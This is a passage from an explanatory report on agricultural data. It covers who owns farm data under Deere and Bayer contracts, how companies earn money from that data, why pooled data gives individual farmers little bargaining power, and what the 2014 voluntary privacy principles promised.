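Bayer's ownership clause begins "As between you and Company", so it establishes only that Bayer does not own the farm's data. It leaves open whether the customer owns the data, because people who did not sign the contract may have a claim.

A landowner could argue that yields and soil tests describe the land and should stay with it. A tenant could answer that the yields came from the tenant's seed, work and machinery. If a hired contractor harvests the field, the data may go first to the contractor's account, because the modem is in the contractor's combine. Money is at stake in these claims, since a landowner who wants to sell a field or let it to someone else would like to have its yield history, and the OECD notes that revealing information about a farm may affect the value of the land.

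The companies leave farmers to resolve competing claims to the data. The voluntary principles of 2014 made farmers responsible for agreeing on the use of data with landowners, tenants and others who have an economic interest, and for uploading only data that they own or have permission to use. Deere's June 2014 contract required customers to guarantee that they had any necessary consent from employees and other third parties. Australian FieldView customers promise to use the service only on land that they own or have a right to use.

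This is understandable, since Deere cannot know what every farm lease contains, but it puts the legal risk on the farmer and gives the account holder practical control. A landowner whose lease doesn't mention data would have to ask the tenant for it, and would have little to rely on if the tenant refused.

### Do farmers know what they have agreed to?

The American Farm Bureau Federation polled more than 400 farmers in 2016. Janzen reported to Congress that 59% were confused about whether their agreements let companies use the data to market other products and services to them. The current Deere and FieldView terms do allow this, and both companies state it in fairly plain language. In the same poll, 67% said they considered how outsiders would use their data when deciding whether to trust a company with it. Many farmers therefore seem to care about the terms but not know what they allow.

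A random sample of 400 farmers would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but Janzen does not report how the Farm Bureau chose its respondents, and the organisation was campaigning on the issue. The poll also asked about confusion rather than testing whether farmers understood their contracts, so a farmer who was sure of the wrong answer would not have counted as confused. There were probably many such farmers, since most respondents to the Farm Bureau's 2014 survey believed they still owned their data, at a time when few contracts addressed the question clearly.

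There is less evidence on whether farmers read the terms at all. Oemichen asked the farmers in Edmonton whether they read their contracts all the way through before agreeing, and few raised their hands. This was only one audience, but these farmers had chosen to attend a conference on digital farming, so they were probably more likely than most to read the terms.

The amount of text would discourage most people from reading it. The Australian FieldView terms incorporate three privacy documents and may also include a software licence, Apple's licence for the iPad app, and extra terms for paid services. Deere's customers would have to read the data statement, several privacy notices, the terms of each service and, if they borrowed from Deere, the finance agreement. Janzen, whose firm drafts such contracts for technology companies, told Congress that there was no standard agreement, so two similar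 products could come with very different contracts.

Bayer can later change the Australian agreement by posting a new version online, and farmers accept the new version by continuing to use FieldView. US customers get somewhat better treatment because Climate promises a prominent notice at login when it makes material changes.

### The case for broad permissions

The companies need some of this access. It lets dealers read fault codes from the office, and Deere needs records from many machines, including those that never broke down, to predict that a part will fail. Patterns in these records also help Deere design better machines and manage warranties.

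Climate makes a similar case for seed. Pooling data from many farms lets it learn which corn hybrids do best on which soils, and Bayer can then produce enough of that seed to meet demand. The company also uses pooled data to develop new seed and pesticides and to improve the models behind its advice to farmers. If farmers could opt out individually, those who did would still benefit from the better seed. A company also can't know in advance what it will learn from the data, so too narrow a list of permitted uses would rule out some useful research.

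These arguments justify some permissions better than others. Remote repair requires one farm's machine data, but not its yield data, and only for as long as the farmer wants the service. Research requires data from many farms, but could probably continue if some refused. Neither requires targeted marketing. Deere already lets customers set marketing preferences and leaves their prescriptions out of its product research, so a company can evidently run a platform without using all the data for every purpose. It could also ask separately for permission to pool data, though some farmers would refuse.

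## How do companies make money from farm data?

Companies make some money from farm data by charging farmers for software. They may make more indirectly, by using the data to help sell seed, chemicals, machines or loans, but this income is hard to measure because it is recorded as ordinary sales.

### A study of data as an asset

In *Harvesting value*, Hackfort, Marquis and Bronson (2024) examined how 14 companies, including Bayer, BASF, Deere and Microsoft, turn farm data into value. They read licence agreements, privacy policies, annual reports, earnings calls, news articles and reports by campaign groups. They used software to code the text, starting with terms such as "ownership" and "third parties" and adding others as they read. The paper is also a chapter of Marquis's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Stewardship of the Land* (2024).

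The paper's term for the process is "assetization," in which a company gains control of something and expects it to bring in money later. A company can use the same yield record in one product after another, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The researchers found that companies tie farmers to their products, use or share farm data in ways that could affect prices, and use the data to develop and market new products.

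Documents can show what a company advertises and what it reserves the right to do, but not what its staff do with the data. Hackfort and colleagues acknowledge that trade secrecy and vague wording kept them from finding that out. Their paper therefore mixes what companies do, what they are permitted to do and what they are suspected of doing, and the table separates these.

| Use of the data | What companies say they do | What their terms allow | What critics fear |
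|---|---|---|---|
| Selling seed and chemicals | Bayer's Seed Advisor recommends Bayer's own corn hybrids | CNH's Raven may target adverts using data the farmer uploads | Advice that suits the seller better than the farm |
| Commodity markets | Bayer's policy is not to speculate | Bayer may hedge its own seed and commodity production | Trading on harvest data before the market has it |
| Prices to farmers | Bayer promises not to price seed using "personal data", except to offer discounts | The promise does not clearly cover yields | Charging each farm what it can afford |
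| Sharing with other businesses | BASF documents farming practices for ethanol plants | BASF may give third parties access to xarvio data "without limitations" | Insurers or landlords using the data against the farmer |

### Subscriptions and fees per acre

Bayer cut the price of FieldView by about 90% between 2018 and 2020. Sales slides for The Climate Corporation's *Climate FieldView Plus* (2018) put the annual subscription at $999, with advanced seed scripts and nitrogen advice at $3 an acre each, or $4 for both. By September 2020 the subscription cost $99, according to Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Bayer digital platforms helping farmers manage operations* (2020), and members of Bayer's rewards programme could get a year free. The cut makes more sense if Bayer mainly wanted more farms on the platform than if it meant to rely on subscription income. Bayer still charges for FieldView,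 though, and in Canada the price now starts at $499 a year.

Deere charges for particular features. For example, farmers need a G5 Advanced licence to use a planting tool that tracks machines and seed levels in Operations Center, according to John Deere. Deere also charges by the acre for See & Spray, a system of cameras on a sprayer's boom that recognises weeds and opens only the nozzles above them. The fee is $1 an acre on fallow land and $5 an acre in a growing crop (John Deere, 2025). From 2026, heavy users can buy an unlimited annual licence instead.

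Customers used See & Spray on more than five million acres in 2025. If Deere had earned the full $5 on each of five million acres, the fees would have totaled $25 million, about 0.05% of its $45.7 billion revenue that year. This estimate excludes what farmers paid for the sprayers and cameras, which was probably much more.

Deere expected digital platform fees to make up 10% of its annual revenue by the end of the decade, according to a 2022 report cited by Hackfort and colleagues. Its revenue for fiscal 2026 was $47.7 billion, according to *Deere Misses Fourth-Quarter Profit Estimates as Farm Equipment Sales Slide* (Faisal, 2026). A tenth of that would be nearly $4.8 billion, almost as much as the $4.86 billion in net income that Deere (2026) reported for the year.

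It is hard to tell how close the company has come. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Deere said at its December 2025 investor day that software and online services would drive recurring revenue. The company lists software subscriptions as one of five sources of the 10% annual sales growth it wants by 2030, but sets no separate target for them. Deere's fiscal 2025 accounts include subscriptions in deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for things it has yet to deliver. Deferred revenue totaled $2.04 billion, but that also includes extended warranties and advance payments for machines, so readers cannot tell from it what the data services earn.

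### Rebates

Bayer uses loyalty schemes to discount its software for farmers who buy its seed and chemicals. In the United States, members of Bayer PLUS Rewards, which pays cash back on more than 70 products, get $100 off a year of FieldView Plus or Premium. In Canada, qualifying farmers can get back half the price of their FieldView subscription through a similar scheme, or about $250 on the $499 plan. Bayer pays for these discounts and recovers the money if members buy more of its products. Hackfort and colleagues report that retailers have also received rebates for signing farmers up, so a shop could sell FieldView at a loss and still make money overall.

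BASF may also have paid farmers to use its digital platform, but the evidence is thin and several years old. Citing a 2018 article, Hackfort and colleagues describe BASF's Grow Smart Rewards as cash back for farmers who used the platform together with the company's pesticides. Trend Hunter's *Farmer-Focused Reward Programs* describes the same scheme as a reward for Arkansas farmers who combined BASF herbicides. BASF's *Simplified Rewards for Your Farm* describes a 2026 Canadian scheme that starts with the purchase of canola seed for 300 acres.

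Both kinds of rebate bring in data, but a farmer loses more by leaving the platform when the discount on chemicals depends on using it, because the crop then costs more to grow. Under Bayer's current offers, a farmer who drops FieldView loses only a discount on FieldView.

### Selling to the farmer whose data it is

Bayer's Seed Advisor uses regional performance data and Bayer's seed library to pick corn hybrids for a farm's location. Bayer aims it mainly at seed dealers, who pass the recommendation on to farmers, and the farmer pays for it by buying the seed. Around the time of the merger, Monsanto's head of research described a wider plan to send farmers satellite images once or twice a day, with warnings of pests, disease or lack of fertiliser. Farmers could then find a remedy among Bayer's products.

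Seed dealers have always recommended the seed they sell. Hackfort and colleagues argue that software is different because many farmers will take its advice as neutral but would discount a salesman's. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask any farmers. The conflict of interest also depends on what else the company sells. Deere can profit from a sprayer that uses less herbicide because it doesn't make herbicide, whereas Bayer earns money from selling it.

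Machinery makers can use data to sell service. When Deere's monitoring predicts a fault, the farmer pays for the service and parts, and avoids a breakdown if the prediction is right.

### Paying for results

With outcome-based pricing, what a farmer pays depends on how the crop turns out. In a Bayer programme that the trade press described in 2019, the company guaranteed a yield or a level of weed control. It compensated the farmer for a shortfall and took a share of any excess, around half by one account.

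Suppose the guarantee is 200 bushels an acre and corn sells for $4 a bushel. If the farmer harvests 210 bushels an acre, the extra corn is worth $40 an acre, and Bayer takes $20 of it. If the harvest is 190 bushels, Bayer owes the farmer $40 an acre. Much as with insurance, the farmer gives up some income in good years for protection in bad ones. Bayer needs reliable yield records to calculate each payment, and records from many farms to set a guarantee that doesn't lose money. BASF has offered a similar deal through xarvio Field Manager, guaranteeing yields for farmers who follow its recommendations.

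In Deere's simpler version, a guarantee introduced in 2025, See & Spray customers owe the per-acre fee only when the system saves them money. Deere bases the charge on the unsprayed area, which the sprayer itself can record.

### Carbon, insurance and credit

Farm records come closest to being the product in carbon programmes. xarvio BIOENERGY tracks the carbon intensity of corn grown for ethanol, meaning the greenhouse gas emissions per unit of fuel. The US government offers the 45Z tax credit for producing low-carbon fuel, and an ethanol plant needs proof of how its corn was grown. Farmers supply that proof by recording their field operations in xarvio. BASF (2026) says US participants may be eligible to benefit from the credit, subject to final government guidance.

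Taxpayer money goes to the ethanol plant, which may pass some of it on to farmers. In a May announcement, BASF (2026) offered plants "audit-ready and verified documentation" and said farmers could "potentially" receive compensation. Before joining, a farmer would want to know how much the plant would pay and who would keep the records if it stopped paying.

Companies also make money from farm data through soil carbon programmes. Bayer pays farmers a yearly sum for adopting certain practices and uses FieldView to verify those practices. Hackfort and colleagues report that in some programmes the company owns the resulting carbon credits and pays the farmer a fixed rate or a share of the sale price. Large agribusinesses are now building the monitoring platforms as well as running the programmes, according to Hackfort and Haas, so the same company can collect the evidence and sell the credit.

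Insurers can use farm data to price risk and settle claims. Farmers Edge, a Canadian farm software company, set up an insurance subsidiary in 2021 to sell parametric policies, which pay out when an index, such as a yield estimated from satellite images, falls below an agreed level. The insurer collects premiums from farmers and saves money by not having to inspect fields. More accurate pricing should make insurance cheaper for low-risk farms and more expensive for the rest.

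Hackfort and colleagues describe Deere's loans as a way to keep customers loyal, but give no example of a lender using a farm's yield records to set the interest rate on its loan.

### Better products and trained models

Deere uses images from See & Spray's cameras to improve the models that recognise weeds, so customers can add to the training data for later versions of the product when they spray their fields. The second generation of the system, for model year 2027, gathers more data. It can map weeds and crop canopy and count emerging corn plants even when the farmer is spraying the whole field, a Deere product manager told AgriNews (*Deere highlights updated sprayer technology*, 2026).

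Hackfort and colleagues make a similar point about Deere's predictive maintenance, saying that farmers give at least two things in return for it, money and data. Providing the data has no direct cost to farmers, though, and they get some of its value back. Deere improved See & Spray with a free software update in 2025. Matt Percy, a Deere vice-president, said in *Inside John Deere's tech innovation strategy* (Daily, 2026) that recurring revenue lets the company reinvest to keep improving technology on existing machines. It is harder to say whether farmers get back as much as their data is worth, since nobody publishes a price for it.

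### Has anyone traded on the data?

In 2014, farmers feared that companies could use live harvest data to trade crop futures. For example, if combines across Iowa were recording better yields than traders expected, a company with that data could sell corn futures before the price fell.

Hackfort and colleagues report no such trade. They cite the clause that lets Bayer hedge its own production risks, and call speculative operations on farm data "the most obvious form of agricultural data assetization". The clause does not support that description, because hedging lowers a company's exposure to the market by fixing a price in advance for something it already has to buy or sell. Permission to hedge also doesn't show that Bayer uses farmers' records to do it.

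The clause still leaves some room for concern. A company that knows how the harvest is going can choose when and how much to hedge, and a well-timed hedge can make money at the expense of whoever took the other side. An outsider would struggle to tell such a hedge from a lucky one, so the lack of a documented case is less reassuring than it would be for a practice that was easier to detect.

### Do individual farmers pay different prices?

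Hackfort and colleagues "did not find explicit evidence" that companies use farm data to set prices or sell it for that purpose, but they suspect that this happens. Bayer dropped a broader 2019 promise, which they take as a sign that it may be using data to price seed. Elsewhere, however, they quote the later policy, which still rules out using personal data for this. A company may narrow a promise because it plans to do what the promise ruled out, or because its lawyers dislike broad promises.

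The researchers also point to the industry's history. Canada's National Farmers Union has accused suppliers of capturing farmers' gains by raising prices when crops sell well. In Germany, 1,500 farmers joined a lawsuit against wholesalers over illegal price-setting for pesticides. These cases are reasons to distrust the companies, but a supplier can raise prices for everyone without data from any farm.

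The closest thing to a documented case concerns land rents. Tillable, a start-up that matched landowners with farmers, partnered with Bayer's Climate Corporation. FieldView users then reported unsolicited offers from Tillable to rent land at specific prices, and suspected that it had used their data to value the land. Tillable denied having had access to the data. The two companies ended the partnership in early 2020 after heavy criticism. Nobody showed that Tillable had received the data, but the episode suggests that farmers' trust is easily lost and that it is hard for farmers to check whether their data has been shared.

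Companies already openly charge farmers different prices. Farmers must belong to Bayer's rewards schemes to get its discounts on FieldView. Under outcome-based pricing, two neighbours who buy the same seed can pay different amounts because their yields differ, but both know the rule in advance. The study documents no case of a seed dealer quoting a farmer a higher price after looking at last year's yields.

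### What farmers gain, and who measured it

The best-supported benefits are those of See & Spray. According to John Deere's own figures, customers cut their use of non-residual herbicide (the kind that kills weeds already growing) by nearly 50% on average in 2025. This saved almost 31 million gallons of herbicide mix, or about six gallons an acre, though much of any spray mix is water.

Deere also paid outside researchers and universities to compare See & Spray with ordinary spraying on soybeans in seven states. Targeted spraying raised yields by an average of 2 bushels an acre, and 4.8 at the upper end, partly because less herbicide landed on the crop. With soybeans at $10 a bushel, the average gain would be worth $20 an acre, four times the $5 fee, before counting the herbicide saved or the cost of the equipment. Beck's Hybrids, a seed company, found a yield benefit in a separate study.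 Deere's sponsorship is a reason for caution, but outside researchers ran the trials, and the herbicide explanation is plausible.

Evidence for other products is weaker. Deere says ExactShot can cut starter fertiliser use by as much as 60% by placing it on the seed instead of along the whole row. Deere itself tested a prototype on 21 farms in six Midwestern states. FAO's *Climate Fieldview* gives a yield increase of up to 6 to 9 bushels an acre for FieldView, but the figure comes from Bayer and describes the best results, not what a typical farmer can expect.

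The largest claim is a projection Deere presented at its December 2025 investor day, based on a model farm of 7,400 acres in Mato Grosso, Brazil, that grows soy and then corn each year. With Deere's technologies, the farm could earn an extra $115 an acre annually, $43 from savings and $72 from additional revenue, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere highlights automation advancements, Brazilian innovation at investor day* (2025). Deere then multiplied this across Brazil's roughly 50 million acres of such land to reach more than $5 billion. Brazilian farmers make about 14 spray passes a year, compared with three for US corn or soy, so they have more to save. But the calculation assumes that every acre benefits as much as the model farm, and Deere was presenting it to investors.

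## Why does pooled data favour the platform over the individual farmer?

A company that has records from thousands of farms loses almost nothing if one farmer refuses to share. The whole pool may be worth a great deal, but each farmer negotiates over a tiny part of it. This largely explains why farmers get software and discounts for their data but are rarely paid money for it.

### Data that many can use at once

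*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) starts from the fact that data is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A seed company, a lender and a university can all work from the same yield map, so society gains when many organisations use the same data. But a company that holds data may hoard it for fear that sharing would help a competitor take its place.

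Nonrivalry also makes data hard to sell. The OECD notes that data costs almost nothing to copy, so in theory its price should be zero. It also notes that a single data point is usually worth little until someone combines it with others. Farmers may also have no use for some of the data they give away. For example, Kenney and colleagues note that the torque a tractor needs to cross certain terrain may mean little to the farmer but can help an engineer design the next tractor.

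### What the neighbours reveal

Farms on similar soil, under the same weather, produce similar records, so each farmer who shares data also reveals something about the others.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how overlap between people's data lowers its price, using an example of two platform users that applies equally well to two neighbouring farms. Suppose the farms are so alike that either one's records reveal nearly everything about the other. The platform values what it can learn about each farm at 1, and the first farmer values privacy at only ½, so the first farmer sells. That sale also tells the platform nearly everything about the second farm. The second farmer may care a lot about privacy but has little left to protect, and will sell for almost nothing. Once the second farmer's data is available, the first farmer can't charge much either, so the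 platform gets both sets of records for almost nothing.

The effect is weaker when the records contain errors, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose both users put the same value *v* on their privacy, and their characteristics have a correlation of *ρ*. In the paper's model, buying one user's data costs the platform *v*/2, and buying both costs

*v*(2 − *ρ*²)² ÷ (4 − *ρ*²)

in total. If the users have nothing in common, that comes to *v*, twice the price of one. At a correlation of 0.9 it comes to 0.44*v*, which is less than the platform would pay for one user's data alone. More generally, the price of a user's data never rises as more people share theirs. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem.

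If all farmers value their privacy less than the platform values their data, sharing is the best outcome overall even at a low price, and the price only determines who gets the gain. Sharing does harm when farmers who badly want secrecy resemble those who share freely. A tenant about to renegotiate the rent might keep every yield map offline and still have few secrets if all the neighbours upload theirs.

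In that model, the payment compensates people for lost privacy. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) reaches a similar result for a data broker. The broker buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, which uses it to set prices. The broker pays each person only for the difference that person's data makes. As the number of people grows, each payment falls towards zero and the total stays below a fixed ceiling, while the broker's revenue grows in proportion to the number of people. The broker can even pay less in total for a large data set than for a small one.

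However, this holds only if the broker anonymises the data. If the producer can tell whose data is whose, each person's payment stays above zero however many others join, because nobody else can supply the information specific to that person. Farm data has both kinds of use, since seed research does not depend on any particular farm's data, while remote repair requires data from the farm concerned.

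### A worked example

The following numbers and formula are invented. Suppose a pool of *n* farms is worth

V(*n*) = V × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

to a company, with V = $1,000,000. Each new farm makes the pool more valuable, but by less than the one before, and the total never reaches a million dollars.

| Farms in the pool | Value of the pool | Value per farm | Added by the last farm |
|---|---|---|---|
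| 10 | $909,091 | $90,909 | $9,091 |
| 100 | $990,099 | $9,901 | $99 |
| 1,000 | $999,001 | $999 | $1 |

Suppose data pooled from 999 farms is worth $999,000, and adding one more farm raises that to $999,001. A farmer who bargains alone can then expect at most about $1, even though the average farm accounts for $999 of the pool's value. The company can treat any farmer as the last to join, so it can pay each of them $1 and get the whole pool for about $1,000. With only ten farms, paying each one what it adds would cost the company nearly $91,000 for a less valuable pool.

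If all 1,000 farmers bargained as one, they could withhold $999,001. Splitting that evenly with the company would give each farmer about $500.

Farmers gain real bargaining power over the pool only when nearly all of them refuse together. If 500 of the 1,000 farmers refuse, the company keeps a pool worth $998,004 and loses $997, or about $2 for each farm that held out. If 900 refuse, it loses about $10 for each, and if 990 refuse, about $91.

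The example assumes that the farms are interchangeable, that the others will share their data regardless of what one farmer does, and that sharing costs the farmer nothing. It leaves out the software and advice that farmers get in return, so $1 is not an estimate of their whole benefit. It also assumes a single buyer, but a farmer who sold the same records to a second buyer would get only about another dollar. The most important assumption is that each farm adds less value than the one before. If every farm added $1,000 however many had already joined, farmers would do as well bargaining alone as in a group.

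A farmer with rare data is in a much stronger position. Suppose the company also wants to advise hop growers, only four farms in the region grow hops, and a pool of hop data could never be worth more than $20,000. By the same formula, the fourth farm adds $20,000 ÷ (4 × 5), or $1,000. The hop pool has a fiftieth of the corn pool's potential value, but one hop grower's records add a thousand times as much as one corn grower's. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find that people whose data is harder to predict get higher prices, although in their model the extra money compensates them for losing more privacy. A corn grower could temporarily be in the same position as the hop grower, for example by having the first field in the state with a new disease. However, a company may decide not to serve a crop with only four growers.

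### Lock-in

Lock-in is a separate problem from data pooling, because it would exist even if no company pooled farmers' data. It occurs when customers who would otherwise switch stay because leaving is too expensive or difficult, and it affects what farmers pay for a service.

Part of the cost of switching comes from losing the records. OECD explains that data on the same field over many years lets a provider fit its advice to that field. A farmer who switches without the history gets less accurate advice, and the current provider has more bargaining power when they renegotiate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year of records makes advice worth $1 more an acre, up to five years. A farmer who starts with none loses $5 an acre in the first season, $4 in the second and so on, for a total of $15 an acre, or $30,000 on a 2,000-acre farm. The old provider could overcharge by nearly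 that much in total before switching became worthwhile.

Farmers who switch platforms benefit from taking their records with them only if the new system can read them. Choices' *Data What Farmers Need to Know* distinguishes mobility, the ability to transfer data between systems, from interoperability, which also lets one system directly use data that another created. Operations Center and FieldView both allow exports, though an exported file may lose much of its usefulness in the transfer. *AgriTrust* (2025), a proposal for sharing farm data without a central owner, therefore goes too far for these two platforms when it states that farmers on companies' platforms often can't move their data at all. Formats may become less of an obstacle as AI agents get better at converting data between systems, which is the hope behind *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025), but agents can't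 convert data that a company won't release.

Staff also get used to a system. Kenney and colleagues cite research showing that crop management software and "smart" tractors require new work routines, and sometimes a different layout of barns or fields. A farm that has made those changes will be reluctant to repeat them just before planting.

Recommendations are the hardest thing to move to another platform. A farmer can download five years of yield maps but not the model that turned them into a nitrogen plan, and a plan calculated in a company's cloud may work only with certain machines. Farmers also risk being left with software that nobody updates if a small provider fails. Those who worry about this have a reason to choose Deere or Bayer, so the risk probably helps the largest companies.

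In *Commons to Code*, a case study for ETC Group, Rosado and Vogliano argue that FieldView reinforces lock-in at every stage from collecting the data to making money from it. The mechanisms are plausible, but the size of the effect is much harder to establish. According to *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, studies of other platforms generally associate lower switching costs with more switching and stronger competition, though some researchers doubt that this always holds. High switching costs can even help customers at first, because a company that expects to keep them has reason to offer a low initial price. Bayer's 90% cut in the price of FieldView would fit that pattern.

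Portability would reduce lock-in, but it would do little to raise the price of pooled data. In the worked example, a farmer who could switch platforms free of charge would still add only $1 to the value of whichever pool they joined.

### Does more data keep attracting more farmers?

Many accounts of platforms describe a feedback loop in which more data produces better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. Kenney and colleagues expect a farm platform's predictions to improve as a larger share of farmers join, and note that such effects often leave a market with one or two winners.

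Jones and Tonetti use a simple model of this loop, in which every sale generates data and the data makes the company's workers more productive. If all companies double their workforce, each one's output rises by a factor of 2 to the power 1 ÷ (1 − η), where η measures how much data contributes to production. If η is 0.1, output rises by a factor of 2.16, only slightly more than the doubling that would occur without data. If η is 0.5, output quadruples. So we need to measure η to know how much the loop matters.

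Evidence from other industries suggests that data has diminishing returns. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product, so four times the history brought only twice the improvement. Adding more products to a category hardly helped. Another study they cite found little evidence that search engines became much more accurate by keeping their logs longer. However, research on online experiments found that rare results can be extremely valuable, which would favour whoever runs the most experiments.

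If farms are like Amazon's products, a long history of one field is worth more than a short history of many, and lock-in matters more than the size of the pool. But a cornfield produces only one harvest a year, so one farmer can't test every hybrid in every kind of season in a lifetime. A large pool covers many combinations of soil and weather in a single year, so extra farms may stay useful for longer than extra products did at Amazon. The same is probably true for cameras that recognise uncommon weeds.

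Diminishing returns also limit the advantage of having a larger pool. In the worked example, a company with 10,000 farms has a pool worth $999,900, only $899 more than that of a competitor with 1,000 farms. The leader's extra data is nearly worthless for the same reason that each farmer's data is. If additional data stayed valuable, the leader would have a large advantage, but each farmer would also have more bargaining power. Critics of the platforms therefore can't assume that extra data adds little value when they explain low prices and a lot when they explain dominance, unless they mean different uses of the data.

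The market looked more like the flat curve in 2020. Kenney and colleagues found that year that no farm platform had pulled decisively ahead, although FieldView had reported 100,000 customers in 2018. The losses the University of Bonn found also count against a strong feedback loop, though a company might accept early losses to start one. The largest companies' other advantages explain their position at least as well as a feedback loop would.

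### Would a price or a property right help?

One response is to create a market for farm data. *Conceptual Design of an Ecosystem for Real Farm Data Collection* (2026) observes that agricultural data has no market price and proposes a platform that would pay farmers for data to train AI, including video of their farms. It argues that a price would let farmers choose their buyers or refuse to sell. That would help farmers who now give data away without knowing it. But the price could be low, and a farmer with ordinary corn records would still compete with every other corn grower, though unusual footage might earn more.

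Another response is to give farmers ownership of their data. In most of Jones and Tonetti's numerical cases, consumers who owned their data sold it widely and the economy came close to its best possible result. However, this finding concerns how widely data gets used, and the model leaves out companies' ability to charge customers different prices. A property right would let farmers refuse to share their data, which has some value, but each farmer's data would still add just $1 to the pool.

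Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could process each person's data before the platform sees it, removing information that reveals something about others. This would protect a tenant who wants to hide yields from a landlord. It would work less well for crop research, because seed recommendations depend on similar fields behaving in similar ways, and the intermediary would remove that similarity from the data.

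### Farmer-owned pools

Cooperatives address the bargaining problem more directly. Farmers have long used them to sell crops and buy supplies, and a data cooperative pools its members' records and negotiates over them as a group. The OECD uses "data trust" for much the same arrangement. Cooperatives also benefit buyers, because a software developer can make one agreement with a cooperative instead of hundreds with individual farmers.

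The record up to 2020 was mixed:

| Organisation | Who controls it | Reach by 2020 | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grower Information Services Cooperative (US) | Farmer members | No figure in OECD's account | Stored and analysed data, and sought deals on members' behalf |
| Ag Data Coalition (US) | Universities, machinery companies and the Farm Bureau | No figure in OECD's account | Stored data and let farmers choose who saw it |
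| Farmers Business Network (US and Canada) | Investors | 9,650 farms, 35 million acres | Compared seed performance and input prices, and sold inputs |
| JoinData (Netherlands) | A cooperative that grew out of a dairy industry consortium | About 15,000 dairy farms | Passed data between parties with no central store |

The Grower Information Services Cooperative came closest to the bargaining model because it aimed to earn money from members' data, but the OECD describes its aims rather than any payments it won. Farmers Business Network had clearer results. According to Kenney and colleagues, its pooled records often led it to recommend lower seeding rates than the seed companies did, which saved farmers money. It presented itself as on the farmer's side, and its customer numbers had tripled since 2016. But it had also raised $368 million from venture capitalists, who would eventually want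 to sell their shares. A new owner could then change the terms, whereas a true cooperative can't be sold without its members' consent.

JoinData reached the most farms, including most of the dairy farms in the Netherlands, so in principle it had the near-complete membership that the worked example requires. But it didn't use that membership to bargain over price. Its purpose was to help data flow between farmers and the banks, insurers and milk processors they chose. It grew out of Smart Dairy, a project that brought together research institutes, dairy cooperatives, equipment suppliers and only seven farms. JoinData shows that thousands of farmers will join a shared system if it makes their work easier, but not that they can get paid for their data.

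Existing cooperatives have built platforms too. InVivo, a French cooperative of cooperatives, bought the farm software company Smag and opened an online marketplace for farm products and services in 2019. Kenney and colleagues expect cooperatives to have fewer conflicts of interest than companies, because the profit goes back to members. A cooperative with a marketplace still has some conflict of interest, because it also benefits when farmers buy more.

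Data cooperatives also face practical obstacles. The OECD reports that incompatible formats make it hard for members to transfer their data, and that some don't want other members to see it. A more basic weakness is that the cooperative usually holds only a copy of data the platform already has. If members' combines still send data on every harvest to Deere, the cooperative can sell access to others, but it can't withhold the data from Deere. To bargain with the platform, members would have to switch off data sharing together and give up the services that depend on it.

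### Public data and public tools

In 2016, Carbonell proposed a different remedy: make anonymised farm data public and have public bodies, such as the USDA, the US National Science Foundation and the European Union's research programme, pay for analytic tools as good as Climate Corporation's. An early example was ISOBlue, a Purdue University project that taught farmers to capture and store their machines' data themselves. More recently, Purdue University's *Realizing the Promise of Digital Agriculture* describes Avena, open-source software from a research centre funded by the National Science Foundation. Avena lets farmers run compatible programs from different companies while the companies keep their code private.

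Public data would let universities and small companies build competing services, the wide use that Jones and Tonetti favour. Farmers would not earn money from it, because nobody needs to buy free data. Bayer and Deere could also use it, and combine it with records that only they have. Carbonell also regards anonymisation as the only way to prevent harmful exploitation, but a commodity trader could profit from an early view of the harvest without knowing whose corn it is.

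Public analysis can reduce that trader's advantage. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published crop monitoring and yield forecasts since 1992, and the OECD says that governments and businesses use them widely. As these free forecasts improve, a company can gain less from a private one. They are based on weather, agricultural and satellite data, so farmers don't have to upload their yield maps.

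### Bargaining as customers

Farmers can also bargain together by withholding purchases, because the companies that collect their data want to sell them machines, seed and chemicals. In the worked example, 500 farmers could withhold data worth only $997. If each of them were about to buy a $500,000 combine, they could also withhold $250 million in orders. They could use those orders to press for better terms on who sees the data, how long the company keeps it and what it may do with it, even if they were never paid for the data.

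The contract changes of 2014 probably owed more to the threat that farmers would buy elsewhere than to the value of any farmer's records, since the Farm Bureau's members were also the companies' customers. That threat is weaker for combines because farmers have few other makers to choose from.

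## What did the voluntary data principles promise, and what did they achieve?

On 13 November 2014, six farm organisations and six companies signed the *Privacy and Security Principles for Farm Data*. The American Farm Bureau Federation had convened the talks, and it signed with the National Farmers Union and the national associations for soybeans, wheat, corn and rice. The companies were Deere, Monsanto's Climate Corporation, DuPont Pioneer, Dow AgroSciences, Beck's Hybrids (a seed company) and Raven Industries (an equipment maker that CNH later bought). CNH and AGCO, the second and third largest sellers of combines, were not among the first signatories.

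In MPR News' *Big data companies agree* (2014), Mary Kay Thatcher, who handled the Farm Bureau's relations with Congress, described the negotiations as sometimes contentious and warned that sometimes "the marketing people write the glossy principles, but the lawyers write the contracts." The Farm Bureau therefore planned a tool that would let farmers check contracts against the principles. In Grassi's *Major Farm Organizations Ratify Data Privacy Policy*, the Farm Bureau's president, Bob Stallman, said the principles gave farmers "a measure of needed certainty".

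### What the signatories agreed, and what they left open

The principles cover thirteen topics, from farmer education to data security, and mostly set out what providers "should" do. The signatories set up no inspections, complaints procedure or penalties. A company that ignored a principle without breaching its own contract risked little beyond bad publicity.

In the ownership principle, the signatories wrote that they "believe" farmers own the information generated on their farms. A statement of belief doesn't create a legal right, and the next sentence makes farmers responsible for agreeing on data use with anyone else who has an economic interest, such as the landowner, the owner of the hardware or the provider itself. The principle also leaves out derived data, although Climate Corporation was claiming that data in its licence the same year.

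Under the principles, a provider needed the farmer's "affirmative and explicit" consent to collect and use data. But a digital contract was enough, so a farmer who clicked "I agree" to reach a planting map had consented to everything in the terms. Providers had to explain which features would stop working if a farmer refused, but they didn't have to offer a version that collected less data.

Companies were also to tell farmers, in a place that was easy to find, that they were collecting the farmers' data and how they would use and disclose it. The signatories didn't say how specific this notice had to be, so a phrase as broad as "to improve our products" might have been enough. They were firmer about contract changes, stating that a provider "will not" change a customer's contract without the customer's agreement. But companies could still treat continued use of the service as agreement,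 as Bayer's Australian terms do.

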